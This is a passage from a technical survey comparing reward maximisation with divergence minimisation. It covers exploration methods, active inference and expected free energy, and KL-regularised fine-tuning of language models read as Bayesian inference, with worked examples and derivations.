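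Either approach can solve this problem. The Bayes-optimal agent maximises reward, including the rewards it could earn with what it learns. Thompson sampling draws actions from a distribution whose spread is meant to reflect the agent's uncertainty. Both work because they take account of what the agent doesn't know, so the critique is no reason to prefer reward maximisation to divergence minimisation.

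Defenders of soft methods can also cite their practical results. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that these algorithms perform extremely well where efficient exploration isn't the bottleneck, and that they are easy to implement and combine well with neural networks. Exploration is less of a problem, for example, for a robot whose reward rises steadily as it walks faster, because almost any behaviour gives it useful feedback.

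### Exploration with language models

A language model starts with a lot of knowledge about which outputs are plausible. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić et al., 2025) combines this knowledge with the single-choice form of VAPOR's objective. A separate model predicts the reward of each candidate text and how uncertain that prediction is. Training then moves the language model's probability of generating each candidate towards the probability that the candidate has the highest reward.

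Menet and colleagues tested the method on improving answers to frequently asked questions, finding heat-stable proteins and designing quantum circuits. In all three tasks it found better candidates than training on predicted reward, with or without an entropy bonus. The starting model still mattered a lot. Leaving the number of qubits out of the prompt made the circuits much worse, and a large learning rate eventually destroyed the model's initial knowledge. Menet and colleagues scored each method by the best single candidate it found, so the results support directed search but don't show whether the final distribution has the right spread.

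Some theory suggests that fine-tuning needs no special exploration. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns from their choices, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives every answer between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its starting probability. The starting model therefore already produces reasonably often any answer that matters to this optimum. The paper proves that trusting the current estimates, with no bonus for uncertainty, gives a regret over T rounds that grows only with log T.

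The bound also contains a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The bound's standard is also lenient because it compares the agent with the KL-penalised optimum, not the best answer. In the problem with 100 actions and a uniform starting policy, an agent at β = 1 that knew about the +2 would meet that standard by taking it only 2.7% of the time.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) instead asks how soon the learned reward ranks the truly best answer first. He proves that the total loss from using the top-ranked answer stays bounded however long learning continues. The proof requires that the starting model can produce the best answer, and that the best answer beats every alternative by a fixed margin under every candidate reward function. Because the result concerns the top-ranked answer, the policy that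 generates the training samples can stay random throughout.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses for uncertainty can fail to steer a model towards unexplored answers when training includes a KL penalty, and it proposes a corrected bonus.

Even if simple methods eventually succeed, directed exploration may need less human feedback, which is expensive. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. The model generated 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm then selected the pair for which the networks' predictions differed most, and used human feedback on that pair. When the task was to label the sentiment of a comment, for example, it selected a pair containing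 "positive" and "neutral" rather than a pair containing two wordings of "positive".

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary training on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Part of the gain came from updating the model continuously and from a small change that kept training stable, but choosing pairs by uncertainty improved the results further. A larger model simulated the human feedback. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this projection extends fitted curves well beyond their data.

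## Active inference: preferences written as a model of the world

K-learning and VAPOR explore because their designers added a bonus for uncertainty. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed active inference as a theory of the brain, and it is meant to produce both goals and curiosity from one quantity, called free energy. The agent has a model of the world in which good outcomes are probable, and it acts so that its observations fit the model, so it needs no separate reward.

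Active inference starts from the free energy principle. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) summarises this principle as the claim that the brain seeks to minimise surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p is the agent's model, so less probable observations are more surprising.

### Free energy in perception

Let s be the hidden state of the world and q(s) the agent's belief about it. The variational free energy is

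F = E[log q(s)] − E[log p(o, s)]

with averages under q. This is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed, so

F = −log p(o) + KL(q(s)||p(s|o))

Free energy is therefore the surprise plus the gap between the agent's belief and the true posterior.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that it rained overnight. The pavement is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.2 otherwise. She looks out and sees a wet pavement, which had a probability of 0.41 and therefore a surprise of 0.89. If she keeps her old belief, her free energy is 1.16. Bayes' rule raises her belief in rain to 66%, and her free energy falls to 0.89. Changing her belief can't lower it any further, because the remaining free energy equals the surprise. To reduce the surprise, she would have to act to change what she observes.

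### Preferences as predictions

Acting to avoid surprise leads to good behaviour only if bad outcomes are surprising. Active inference therefore gives the agent a biased prior over observations, p̃(o), in which preferred observations have high probability. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. A designer who starts with a reward can set p̃(o) proportional to exp(r(o)/β).

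Control as inference uses the same exponential but attaches the reward to an optimality variable and conditions on success. Active inference has no success event to condition on because the preferences are already part of the model. Rosas and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the two frameworks.

To choose actions, the agent has to evaluate observations it hasn't made yet. It does so with the expected free energy of a plan π, which is usually a fixed sequence of actions:

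G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o)||q(s|π))]

The averages are over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. The first term is small when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second is the information gain, which measures how far the observations should move the agent's beliefs from q(s|π), what it would believe before seeing them. The agent picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G(π)).

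A traveller at a fork thinks the two roads are equally likely to lead to the village. She can sit on a bench or read a signpost. Her preferences give the bench a probability of 0.3, and each of the two possible signs, "left" and "right", a probability of 0.2. She learns nothing from the bench, so its expected free energy is −log 0.3 = 1.20. The signpost's is −log 0.2 − log 2 = 0.92, so she reads it 57% of the time, although she prefers the bench to either sign. If the signpost points at random, the information gain disappears, its expected free energy rises to 1.61, and she reads it 40% of the time.

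The formula measures how much the traveller learns but not whether she can use it. Her information gain would be the same if she had no interest in the village. Gershman points out that an agent planning several steps ahead to maximise reward will seek information anyway, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. Such an agent would read the sign only if the choice of road affected its reward.

### Evidence and divergence

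A distribution of preferences can guide an agent in two ways, which Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call evidence objectives and divergence objectives. If p(o) is the distribution of observations that the agent's behaviour produces, then

evidence: maximise E[log p̃(o)]

divergence: minimise KL(p(o)||p̃(o)) = −E[log p̃(o)] − H(p(o))

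The two differ only by the entropy of the observations.

Suppose an agent can go to place A or place B, and its preferences weight A at 0.7 and B at 0.3.

| Visits to A | Expected log preference | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |

Maximising the expected log preference sends the agent to A every time. Minimising the divergence splits its visits 70/30.

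Both agents have the same generative model of where they want to be, but one of them collapses completely. Korbak and colleagues describe an agent as a generative model when they appeal to these frameworks, but that description alone doesn't rule out collapse. The agent must also have an objective that penalises it for missing part of the target distribution. The target must be spread out too, because, as Millidge and colleagues note, the two objectives become identical when the preferences have one very sharp peak.

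They also compared the objectives on a target with two humps, a broad one centred on 1 and a narrower one centred on 4. The distribution they adjusted also had two humps, with free positions and widths. Under the evidence objective, it shrank to a spike at the target's highest point. Under the divergence objective, it matched the target almost exactly, which was possible because the adjustable family contained the target.

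Expected free energy combines a divergence with a penalty for noise. When observations are discrete and the agent's inference is exact,

G(π) = KL(q(o|π)||p̃(o)) + E[H(p(o|s))]

where the last term is the average randomness of observations once the state is known. In the traveller's case, the working and the broken signpost both have a divergence of 0.92. The broken one has an extra 0.69 of noise, which brings it to 1.61.

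This complicates the main claim of Millidge and colleagues, that divergence objectives give rise to information-seeking. They argue that minimising a divergence favours varied observations, and that the entropy of observations includes the information gain. But that entropy also includes noise, so a traveller who minimised the divergence alone would find a randomly spinning signpost exactly as attractive as an accurate one.

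How often the agent goes to each place also depends on how it picks a plan. With one plan for each place, choosing in proportion to exp(−G) gives the 70/30 split, but always taking the plan with the lowest G sends the agent to A every time. If ten routes lead to A and one to B, the same sampling sends it to A 96% of the time, because each route counts separately. Randomness in actions differs from variety in outcomes. This is also why Millidge and colleagues class control as inference, which gives a bonus for random actions, as an evidence objective.

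*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that when policies respond to observations rather than follow a fixed plan, expected free energy is a convex function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Expected reward is linear in those frequencies, whereas a curved objective can have its only optimum between the extremes, as with the 70/30 split.

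### One divergence for perception and action

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, go further and put beliefs and observations into a single divergence. Let x be everything the agent senses, and let z be everything else that it can vary, such as its beliefs, its skills or its actions. The agent minimises

KL[actual(x, z)||target(x, z)]

The actual distribution describes what happens, including what the agent comes to believe. The target distribution is both the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Perception lowers the divergence between the two by changing beliefs to fit the inputs, and action lowers it by changing the inputs to fit the beliefs.

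There are two useful ways to split this divergence. The first is

E KL[actual(z|x)||target(z)] − E[log target(x|z) − log actual(x)]

Here the beliefs should stay close to the prior while predicting the inputs well. The log actual(x) term favours varied inputs. If the agent learns from a fixed dataset, it can't change this term, and the remaining terms are the variational free energy of perception.

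The second split is

E KL[actual(x|z)||target(x)] − E[log target(z|x) − log actual(z)]

Now the inputs should match the preferred inputs and also reveal z. If z is an unknown fact about the world, the second term favours experiments that uncover it. If z is a skill the agent has chosen to use, the term favours skills with recognisably different effects.

In both splits, the bracketed term is a lower bound on the mutual information between x and z, which is how much each reveals about the other. How useful the bound is depends on the target. A narrow target only scores inputs. One example is exp(r(x)) rescaled to sum to one, which gives ordinary reward-driven behaviour. Because a narrow target does not link x and z, target(z|x) is just target(z), and the bracketed term in the second split is never positive. An expressive target, such as a large neural network that predicts inputs from hidden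 causes, does link them, so the agent can lower its divergence by finding informative inputs.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently expressive world model could make task rewards optional. They say that their findings are conceptual and that the paper includes no empirical study. They also note that any system that has reached a steady state can be described as minimising a KL divergence, if its actual behaviour is taken as the target. Describing an agent this way is therefore no evidence that it behaves sensibly, and how much the description explains depends on the choice of target.

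### The dark room

A well-known objection to the free energy principle is that if organisms minimised surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in one.

The usual reply to the dark-room objection is that the room is surprising to an animal whose model predicts food, warmth and company. A hungry animal in the dark keeps making observations that are improbable under its biased prior, so it leaves. This reply works by putting the animal's needs into the prior, which then serves as a reward function.

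A second reply changes the objective from surprise to divergence. Suppose an agent's target gives darkness a probability of 0.2 and each of eight sights in a garden a probability of 0.1. Darkness has a surprise of 1.61 and each garden sight 2.30, so an agent that minimises average surprise stays in the dark room. But staying there gives a divergence of 1.61, while wandering evenly among the eight garden sights gives 0.22. Divergence is lowest when the agent spends 20% of its time in the dark and divides the rest evenly among the garden sights. The dark room is another case of collapse, and matching the target prevents it for the same reason as before.

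Hafner and colleagues similarly argue that minimising surprise can have trivial solutions, whereas minimising a divergence leads an agent to visit inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to predict them. In environments where the entropy of the inputs is constant, they rely on information gain to prevent collapse. This may work only temporarily, because an agent that has explored the whole garden has little left to learn there. Millidge, Seth and Buckley expect that in an ultimately deterministic world the information gain will fall to zero, leaving expected free energy equal to the evidence objective. The agent would then return to the dark room unless it preferred to be elsewhere.

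### Does expected free energy follow from free energy?

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of the free energy principle. Their argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that this doesn't settle which quantity counts as free energy in the future. They compare two candidates:

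free energy of the future = E[log q(s|o)] − E[log p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = E[log q(s|π)] − E[log p̃(o, s)]

The first, more natural candidate uses the agent's belief after the observation, as variational free energy does in the present. The second, expected free energy, uses the agent's belief before the observation, and equals the first minus the information gain. On this account, the agent is curious because its designer included the information gain term in the objective.

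The free energy of the future does not encourage exploration. Millidge and colleagues add that it actively discourages exploration, but this depends on how one writes the preferences. If they are part of the probability of an observation given the state, information gain counts against a plan. If they are over observations alone, as in the traveller's case, information gain drops out.

The paper's own proposal is to minimise the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, KL(q(o, s|π)||p̃(o, s)). This objective keeps the information gain and reduces to ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so it covers both perception and planning. It also separates an accurate model of what will happen from a biased model of what the agent wants, so the agent can have goals without distorting its predictions. But it lacks the penalty for noise, so it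 too favours broken signposts. The paper objects only to the claim that the free energy principle requires expected free energy, not to using it.

A reply, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025, 2026), shows that planning with expected free energy amounts to minimising variational free energy in a model with extra "epistemic priors", which make informative plans more probable. The 2025 version says that this restores the link with the free energy principle. The result does show that planning with expected free energy is compatible with the principle. But the extra priors were added to produce information-seeking, so it doesn't show that an agent without them would violate the principle.

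The priors also depend on the beliefs the agent is trying to compute. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) removes this circularity by rewriting the priors as entropy terms in the objective. The paper finds that these terms aren't sufficient either, because without the correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues introduced for planning, the agent may count on lucky outcomes that its policy can't bring about.

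They tested the result in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid hidden holes, and one action makes its sensors accurate for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, it can check three rocks of unknown quality before deciding whether to collect them or leave. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan makes its sensors more accurate for one step.

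| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Earlier active inference method | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method gives credit for reaching states with clear observations but not for learning about the fixed layout. That was enough in Frozen Lake, but in RockSample the method walked straight to the exit, as the preferences-only method did, because collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average. The full method checked the rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones.

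These results show that the information term matters a great deal for agents of this kind. They are weaker evidence against reward maximisation, because Nuijten and colleagues didn't include a planner that works out how it would use each reading. Such a planner would check a rock purely because the reading might lead to reward.

### A change of notation?

Gershman's more basic objection is that there's no obvious reason for utility to follow probability. Someone born into poverty may think it highly probable that they will lack basic goods, but that doesn't make it desirable. Supporters can answer that evolution has given us priors under which bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in them left fewer descendants. Gershman replies that if a theorist can choose probabilities to match the utilities, this part of the theory is ordinary Bayesian decision theory in a different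 notation.

The algebra supports him. If p̃(o) = exp(r(o)/β)/Z, then

E[log p̃(o)] = E[r(o)]/β − log Z

Since Z doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, maximising the expected log preference is the same as maximising the expected reward. Writing preferences as a distribution therefore makes a difference only when the objective includes another term. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) also brings the two approaches closer by deriving an equivalent of active inference from control as inference with partial observations.

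Results on standard tests support the same conclusion. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) ran an active inference agent on three control tasks, averaging over five runs. The agent beat two standard algorithms at balancing a pole and at swinging up a jointed arm, but a simple policy-gradient method clearly beat it at landing a spacecraft. Equal performance is not a problem for active inference as a theory of the brain, but it gives engineers little reason to switch from reinforcement learning.

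Da Costa and colleagues proved in 2023 that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference, a result that Rosas and colleagues summarise. It applies to a finite problem with known transition probabilities, where preferences over states are proportional to exp(R(s)/β) and β falls to zero. The preference term grows in proportion to 1/β while the information gain stays bounded, so in the limit only reward affects the agent's choices. If the 70/30 preference corresponds to β = 1, then at β = 0.1 the weights are 99.98% and 0.02%. The agent still has a generative model and still minimises a divergence, but its target now puts almost all the probability on the preferred state.

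In the proof, standard active inference, which compares fixed plans, reaches the reward-maximising optimum only when it looks one step ahead. Over more steps, a fixed plan can't react to chance. If a coin toss after the first step decides which of two doors will open, a fixed plan picks the right door half the time, whereas a policy that uses the result of the toss always picks it. A recursive version, sophisticated inference, considers what the agent would do after each possible outcome and reaches the optimum over any finite number of steps.

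### When matching makes sense

Splitting visits 70/30 between A and B is sensible for someone who wants a mixture, but if A is better on every visit, each trip to B is a loss. You can't tell from the weights alone which case applies. Under the exponential rule, a reward difference of 0.85β always produces a 70/30 target, whether or not anyone wants to visit B 30% of the time.

People often choose options about as often as they pay out, a habit psychologists call probability matching. If one option pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, they choose the second about 10% of the time. This wins 82% of the time, while always choosing the first would win 90%. Millidge, Seth and Buckley suggest that such people may be minimising a divergence instead of maximising reward.

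The explanation needs an unusual target. Suppose the person has preferences about winning and losing, not about the options themselves. A divergence minimiser would then choose the better option every time if its target win rate were 90% or more. It would choose the worse option 10% of the time only if its target win rate were 82%, that is, if it wanted to lose 18% of the time. A more natural explanation has to assume that people want to choose each option in proportion to its payout, which is close to assuming the habit itself.

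Millidge, Seth and Buckley also defend matching as a way to keep learning when payouts may change. Sampling the worse option does reveal whether it has improved. But the paper includes no experiment that tests this, and matching is a crude way to explore, because the agent samples the worse option just as often when it has nothing left to learn about it.

Serving many people doesn't automatically justify matching either. Suppose 70% of readers want a mystery and 30% want a romance, and an assistant can't tell which reader is which. Always writing a mystery satisfies 70% of them, while matching the proportions satisfies only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Matching is worth that loss when someone uses the outputs as a collection, like a reader who comes back every night, or a forecaster who needs the share of simulations with a storm to equal the chance of a storm.

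## Fine-tuning a language model as a Bayesian update

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want to keep most of what it can already do. The base model writes fluently and in many different ways, and training should make good outputs more likely without losing that. A common method, KL-regularised reinforcement learning, therefore rewards good outputs and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. For a policy q, a base model π₀ and a finished output x, the objective is

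J(q) = E[r(x)] − β KL(q||π₀)

where E averages over the outputs of q. Todorov and Kappen put the same penalty on control, with passive dynamics where the base model now stands.

### The target inside the objective

Take the base model's probability for each output, multiply it by exp(r(x)/β), and rescale so that the results sum to one. This gives the tilted distribution:

p_β(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = ∑ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

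Maximising J turns out to be the same as moving q towards p_β. Dymetman proves it by expanding the reverse KL between them:

KL(q||p_β) = E[log q(x) − log p_β(x)]

= E[log q(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

= KL(q||π₀) − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

The first two terms of the last line equal −J(q)/β, so

J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q||p_β)]

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on q, so J is at most β log Z, and only the tilted distribution reaches this maximum. If the network can't represent the tilted distribution, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL from that distribution. The exponential here follows from the penalty, whereas in control as inference it came from the definition of the optimality variable and had to be justified.

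Korbak and colleagues read the tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, meaning the evidence that the reward supplies about each output. Dividing J by β gives

J(q)/β = E[r(x)/β] − KL(q||π₀)

which is the evidence lower bound with r(x)/β as the log-likelihood. Fine-tuning is then variational inference. As with the optimality variable, the designer may first have to subtract a constant from the rewards, which lowers J by the same amount for every policy.

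In their example, r(x) is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and the tilted distribution is exactly the base model's distribution over texts given that the text is inoffensive. At other temperatures, this Bayesian interpretation is less exact. Setting β = 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent judges had both found the text inoffensive, and β = 0.1 corresponds to ten judges. If there was only one judge, using a low temperature means counting the same evidence several times.

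### Right-or-wrong rewards

In Dymetman's earlier example, the first three of five outputs are correct. With a reward of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones, the tilt multiplies the first three probabilities by exp(1/β) and leaves the other two unchanged before normalisation. At β = 1 the factor is 2.718, so Z = 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 = 1.859, and the first output's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2718/1.859 = 0.146.

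| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 73% |
| Tilted, β = 0.45 | 0.180 | 0.397 | 0.325 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 90% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first in every row. The β = 1 row is the Bayesian posterior for an output after it passes a checker that accepts every correct output and accepts wrong ones 37% of the time. At β = 0.45, the checker accepts wrong outputs 11% of the time. As β approaches 0, that rate falls to zero and the posterior becomes the filtered distribution, which is the base model with the wrong outputs removed.

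Expected reward rated the filtered distribution no higher than a policy that always gives the first output, but the penalty separates them. The filtered distribution has a KL divergence of log 2 = 0.69 from the base model, and the collapsed policy has one of log 10 = 2.30, so the filtered distribution has the higher J at every positive β. Dymetman proves that no other fully correct distribution is as close to the base model. Let A be the base model's share of correct outputs and p* the filtered distribution. On correct outputs π₀(x) = A p*(x), so any q that produces only correct outputs satisfies

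KL(q||π₀) = KL(q||p*) − log A

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p*. As β shrinks, the penalty ends up as little more than a tie-breaker among correct policies, and it breaks the tie in favour of the filtered distribution. At β = 0 the tie returns. All this concerns the best of all possible distributions, and a real network may be unable to represent it.

### What a value of β means

The number β doesn't by itself tell a developer how often the model will be right. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman gives the conversion. If μ is the share of correct outputs under the tilted distribution, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct output by exp(1/β):

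μ/(1 − μ) = exp(1/β) × A/(1 − A)

Solving for β gives

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A)]

To aim for 90% correct, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, which means leaving the model as it is. Keeping β fixed instead gives very different targets:

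| Base model correct | Target at β = 0.45 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

Dymetman objects that using one β for several base models confounds how high the target is with how good each model was at the start. He suggests choosing μ, estimating A from a batch of the base model's outputs, and computing β from the two. The problem also arises within a single model, because each prompt has its own A. The same β can imply a near-perfect target on easy problems and a very low one on hard problems.

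These differences mostly vanish at low temperatures. According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the training library open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05. With a reward of 0 or 1 for each whole text, that value would multiply the odds of success by e²⁰, or about 485 million. For a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, the target success rate would be 99.8%. A trained model that still often fails such a problem hasn't reached its target, and lowering β further would hardly change that target.

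Lambert also describes an older method that avoids choosing a fixed β. The first paper to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence from the base model. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when the divergence was below it, by at most 2% at a time. This makes runs easier to compare, but it doesn't determine the share of correct outputs either. A divergence of 0.37 is enough to raise a model from 50% to 90% correct, but it can raise a model that starts at 10% only to about 43%.

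### The case for the Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading explains why fine-tuning works. In their account, the KL penalty turns reward maximisation into inference, so the model has a whole distribution to match and keeps the fluency and variety of the base model. On this view, developers who added the penalty to stop their models degenerating had found the correct objective without knowing why it was correct.

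The five outputs support them, since the correct answers keep their relative probabilities at every temperature. But the variety in that target came from the base model, and the reward didn't reduce it because all correct answers had the same reward. If one answer has even a slightly higher reward than the others, a low enough β puts nearly all of the target's probability on that answer.

Their other main argument concerns the division of labour. Modelling means deciding what distribution the model should have, and inference means getting a network to produce samples from it. Exponentiating a reward is only one way to choose a target. Suppose a chatbot must never curse but should otherwise behave as before. A designer can define b(x) = 0 if the text x contains a curse and b(x) = 1 if it doesn't, and set the target to

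π₀(x) b(x) / Z

The paper swaps the two values of b. If the base model curses in 4% of its texts, Z is 0.96, and every clean text becomes about 4% more likely. Several methods can approximate a given target. KL-regularised reinforcement learning changes the network's weights, while rejection sampling draws texts from the unchanged model and discards them until an acceptable one appears.

Separating the two steps helps a developer find the source of a model's errors. Suppose a base model is right half the time, β is 0.45, and the trained model is right 80% of the time. The target was right only 90% of the time, so half of the remaining errors come from the target itself, and better training won't remove them. The other half come from poor approximation. A developer can't distinguish the two from the average reward alone.

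Reward maximisers also separate specifying a goal from pursuing it, since one person can write the reward and another can choose the algorithm. A target distribution adds a way to state goals about the outputs as a whole. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models with no Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of wanting half of all generated texts to mention women. They say that reward maximisation can't express this, because a reward scores one text at a time.

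Maximising expected reward alone would push the share of texts that mention women towards 100%, but with a KL penalty the designer can set the share by choosing β. Suppose each text that mentions a woman gets a reward of 1, and the base model produces such texts 20% of the time. Dymetman's formula with A = 0.2 and μ = 0.5 gives β = 1/log 4 = 0.72. At that temperature, exactly half of the texts from the tilted distribution mention women, and no other distribution with that share is closer to the base model. The designer needs to know the base rate and choose β deliberately, which is easier for someone who thinks of β as selecting a target.

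### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-regularised reinforcement learning succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Their argument borrows the idea of a double dissociation from neuropsychology, where finding one patient who has lost only the first of two abilities and another who has lost only the second is evidence that the abilities are separate. In fine-tuning, maximising reward without minimising a divergence leads to degenerate models, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. For example, generative distributional control minimises the forward KL instead of the reverse KL and gets comparable results.

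The claim about maximising reward without a divergence term looked stronger in 2022 than it does now. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models and for models that use tools have no KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up learning, and Kimi K3 uses no reference model. Lambert and his collaborators found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in their recipe for terminal agents but also lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. He attributes the trend to the use of programs that check answers, which are much harder to exploit than learned reward models.

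These models are useful, so training on reward without a penalty doesn't always cause degeneration. It can still reduce variety, as the falling pass@256 of Yue and colleagues' model showed, but that model didn't come close to repeating a single text.

Lambert notes that the exact equivalence with reverse KL minimisation holds only when the objective includes the KL penalty. Without it, there is no tilted distribution that training provably approaches, so the theorem doesn't explain the outcome. A defender of the Bayesian reading could still point to evidence, cited by Lambert, that a model learning from its own samples tends to settle on solutions near the base model even with no penalty. This may well be part of why training without the penalty works.

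The claim about divergence without reinforcement learning also needs qualifying, because the target in generative distributional control still includes a score for the outputs. The method does not maximise expected reward, so the comparison can show only that this maximisation is unnecessary.

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, accept the Bayesian argument but point out that it derives the objective without showing how to optimise it. A reward model scores finished text, and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step that produces it, so developers use reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SuperHF instead samples 16 answers for each prompt, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and trains on it with ordinary supervised learning, adding a KL term that keeps the model near the base model.

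Mukobi and colleagues compared the methods on models derived from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, over a wide range of training settings. Training diverged in 37% of PPO runs, and only 15% of PPO runs increased the reward, compared with 85.4% of SuperHF runs. Starting from a model already trained to follow instructions, SuperHF also reached a higher average reward than PPO. These results are good evidence that developers can do without PPO. They don't separate the effect of reward from that of divergence, because SuperHF picks its training data by reward and its results depended heavily on its KL term.

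### More than a new name?

Any objective of this kind can also be written as an expected reward. Korbak and colleagues do this themselves by putting the penalty inside the reward:

J(q) = E[r′(x)], where r′(x) = r(x) − β log(q(x)/π₀(x))

They call this a redescription that happens to be correct, and object that it gives no reason for choosing r′. The new reward is odd because an ordinary reward depends only on what the agent does, while r′ also falls as the agent becomes more likely to do it. In the five-output example at β = 0.45, the tilted distribution gives the first output a probability of 0.180, so its adjusted reward is 1 − 0.45 log(0.180/0.10) = 0.73. For a wrong output, the adjusted reward is 0 − 0.45 log(0.049/0.25), which is also 0.73. At the optimum every output has the same adjusted reward, β log Z, so shifting probability from one output to another would not increase the expected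 adjusted reward.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues work out when a reward that depends on the policy causes trouble. If R(x) is such a reward and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, then

∇E[R(x)] = E[∇R(x)] + E[R(x) ∇log q(x)]

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the last term, since a fixed reward has no gradient. With the KL penalty, ∇r′(x) = −β ∇log q(x), which averages to zero under q because probabilities sum to one. A standard algorithm can therefore treat r′ as fixed and still follow the correct gradient, so reinforcement learning software can do variational inference without modification.

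Training with the forward KL is different. To lower KL(p||q) for some target p, the policy should follow

E[(p(x)/q(x)) ∇log q(x)]

This update has the form of a policy gradient with p(x)/q(x) as the reward, but it doesn't maximise the average reward, which is ∑ p(x) = 1 for any policy q that covers the target. The extra term, which comes from the reward's dependence on q, doesn't vanish here and would cancel the whole gradient if included. The algorithm works only because it treats the ratio as fixed, as inverse probability scaling did.

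So forward KL training is not equivalent to expected-reward maximisation. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, which is strictly broader. Most of the extra breadth comes from the choice of divergence. The choice of target adds less, because setting r(x) = β log(p(x)/π₀(x)) yields any target p that covers the same outputs as the base model.

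Techniques from reinforcement learning still carry over to forward KL training. Policy gradients are noisy, and reinforcement learning reduces the noise by subtracting the average reward from each reward. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues did the same for forward KL training, where the average is a constant that doesn't have to be estimated again after each update. The trained models met their constraints better, and training needed fewer samples and was more stable with small batches.

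### The reply from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning researcher might object that the paper defines the field too narrowly. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) lists many established methods that add an entropy or KL term, including soft Q-learning, trust-region methods and learning from recorded data. If such terms are standard, collapse results from leaving them out and is no argument against the framework.

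Brekelmans and colleagues also supply a motive for the penalty that doesn't mention Bayes. It extends the earlier robustness result for entropy by putting the base model in place of a uniform policy. The adversary may subtract an amount Δ(x) from the reward of each output, provided that

∑ π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1

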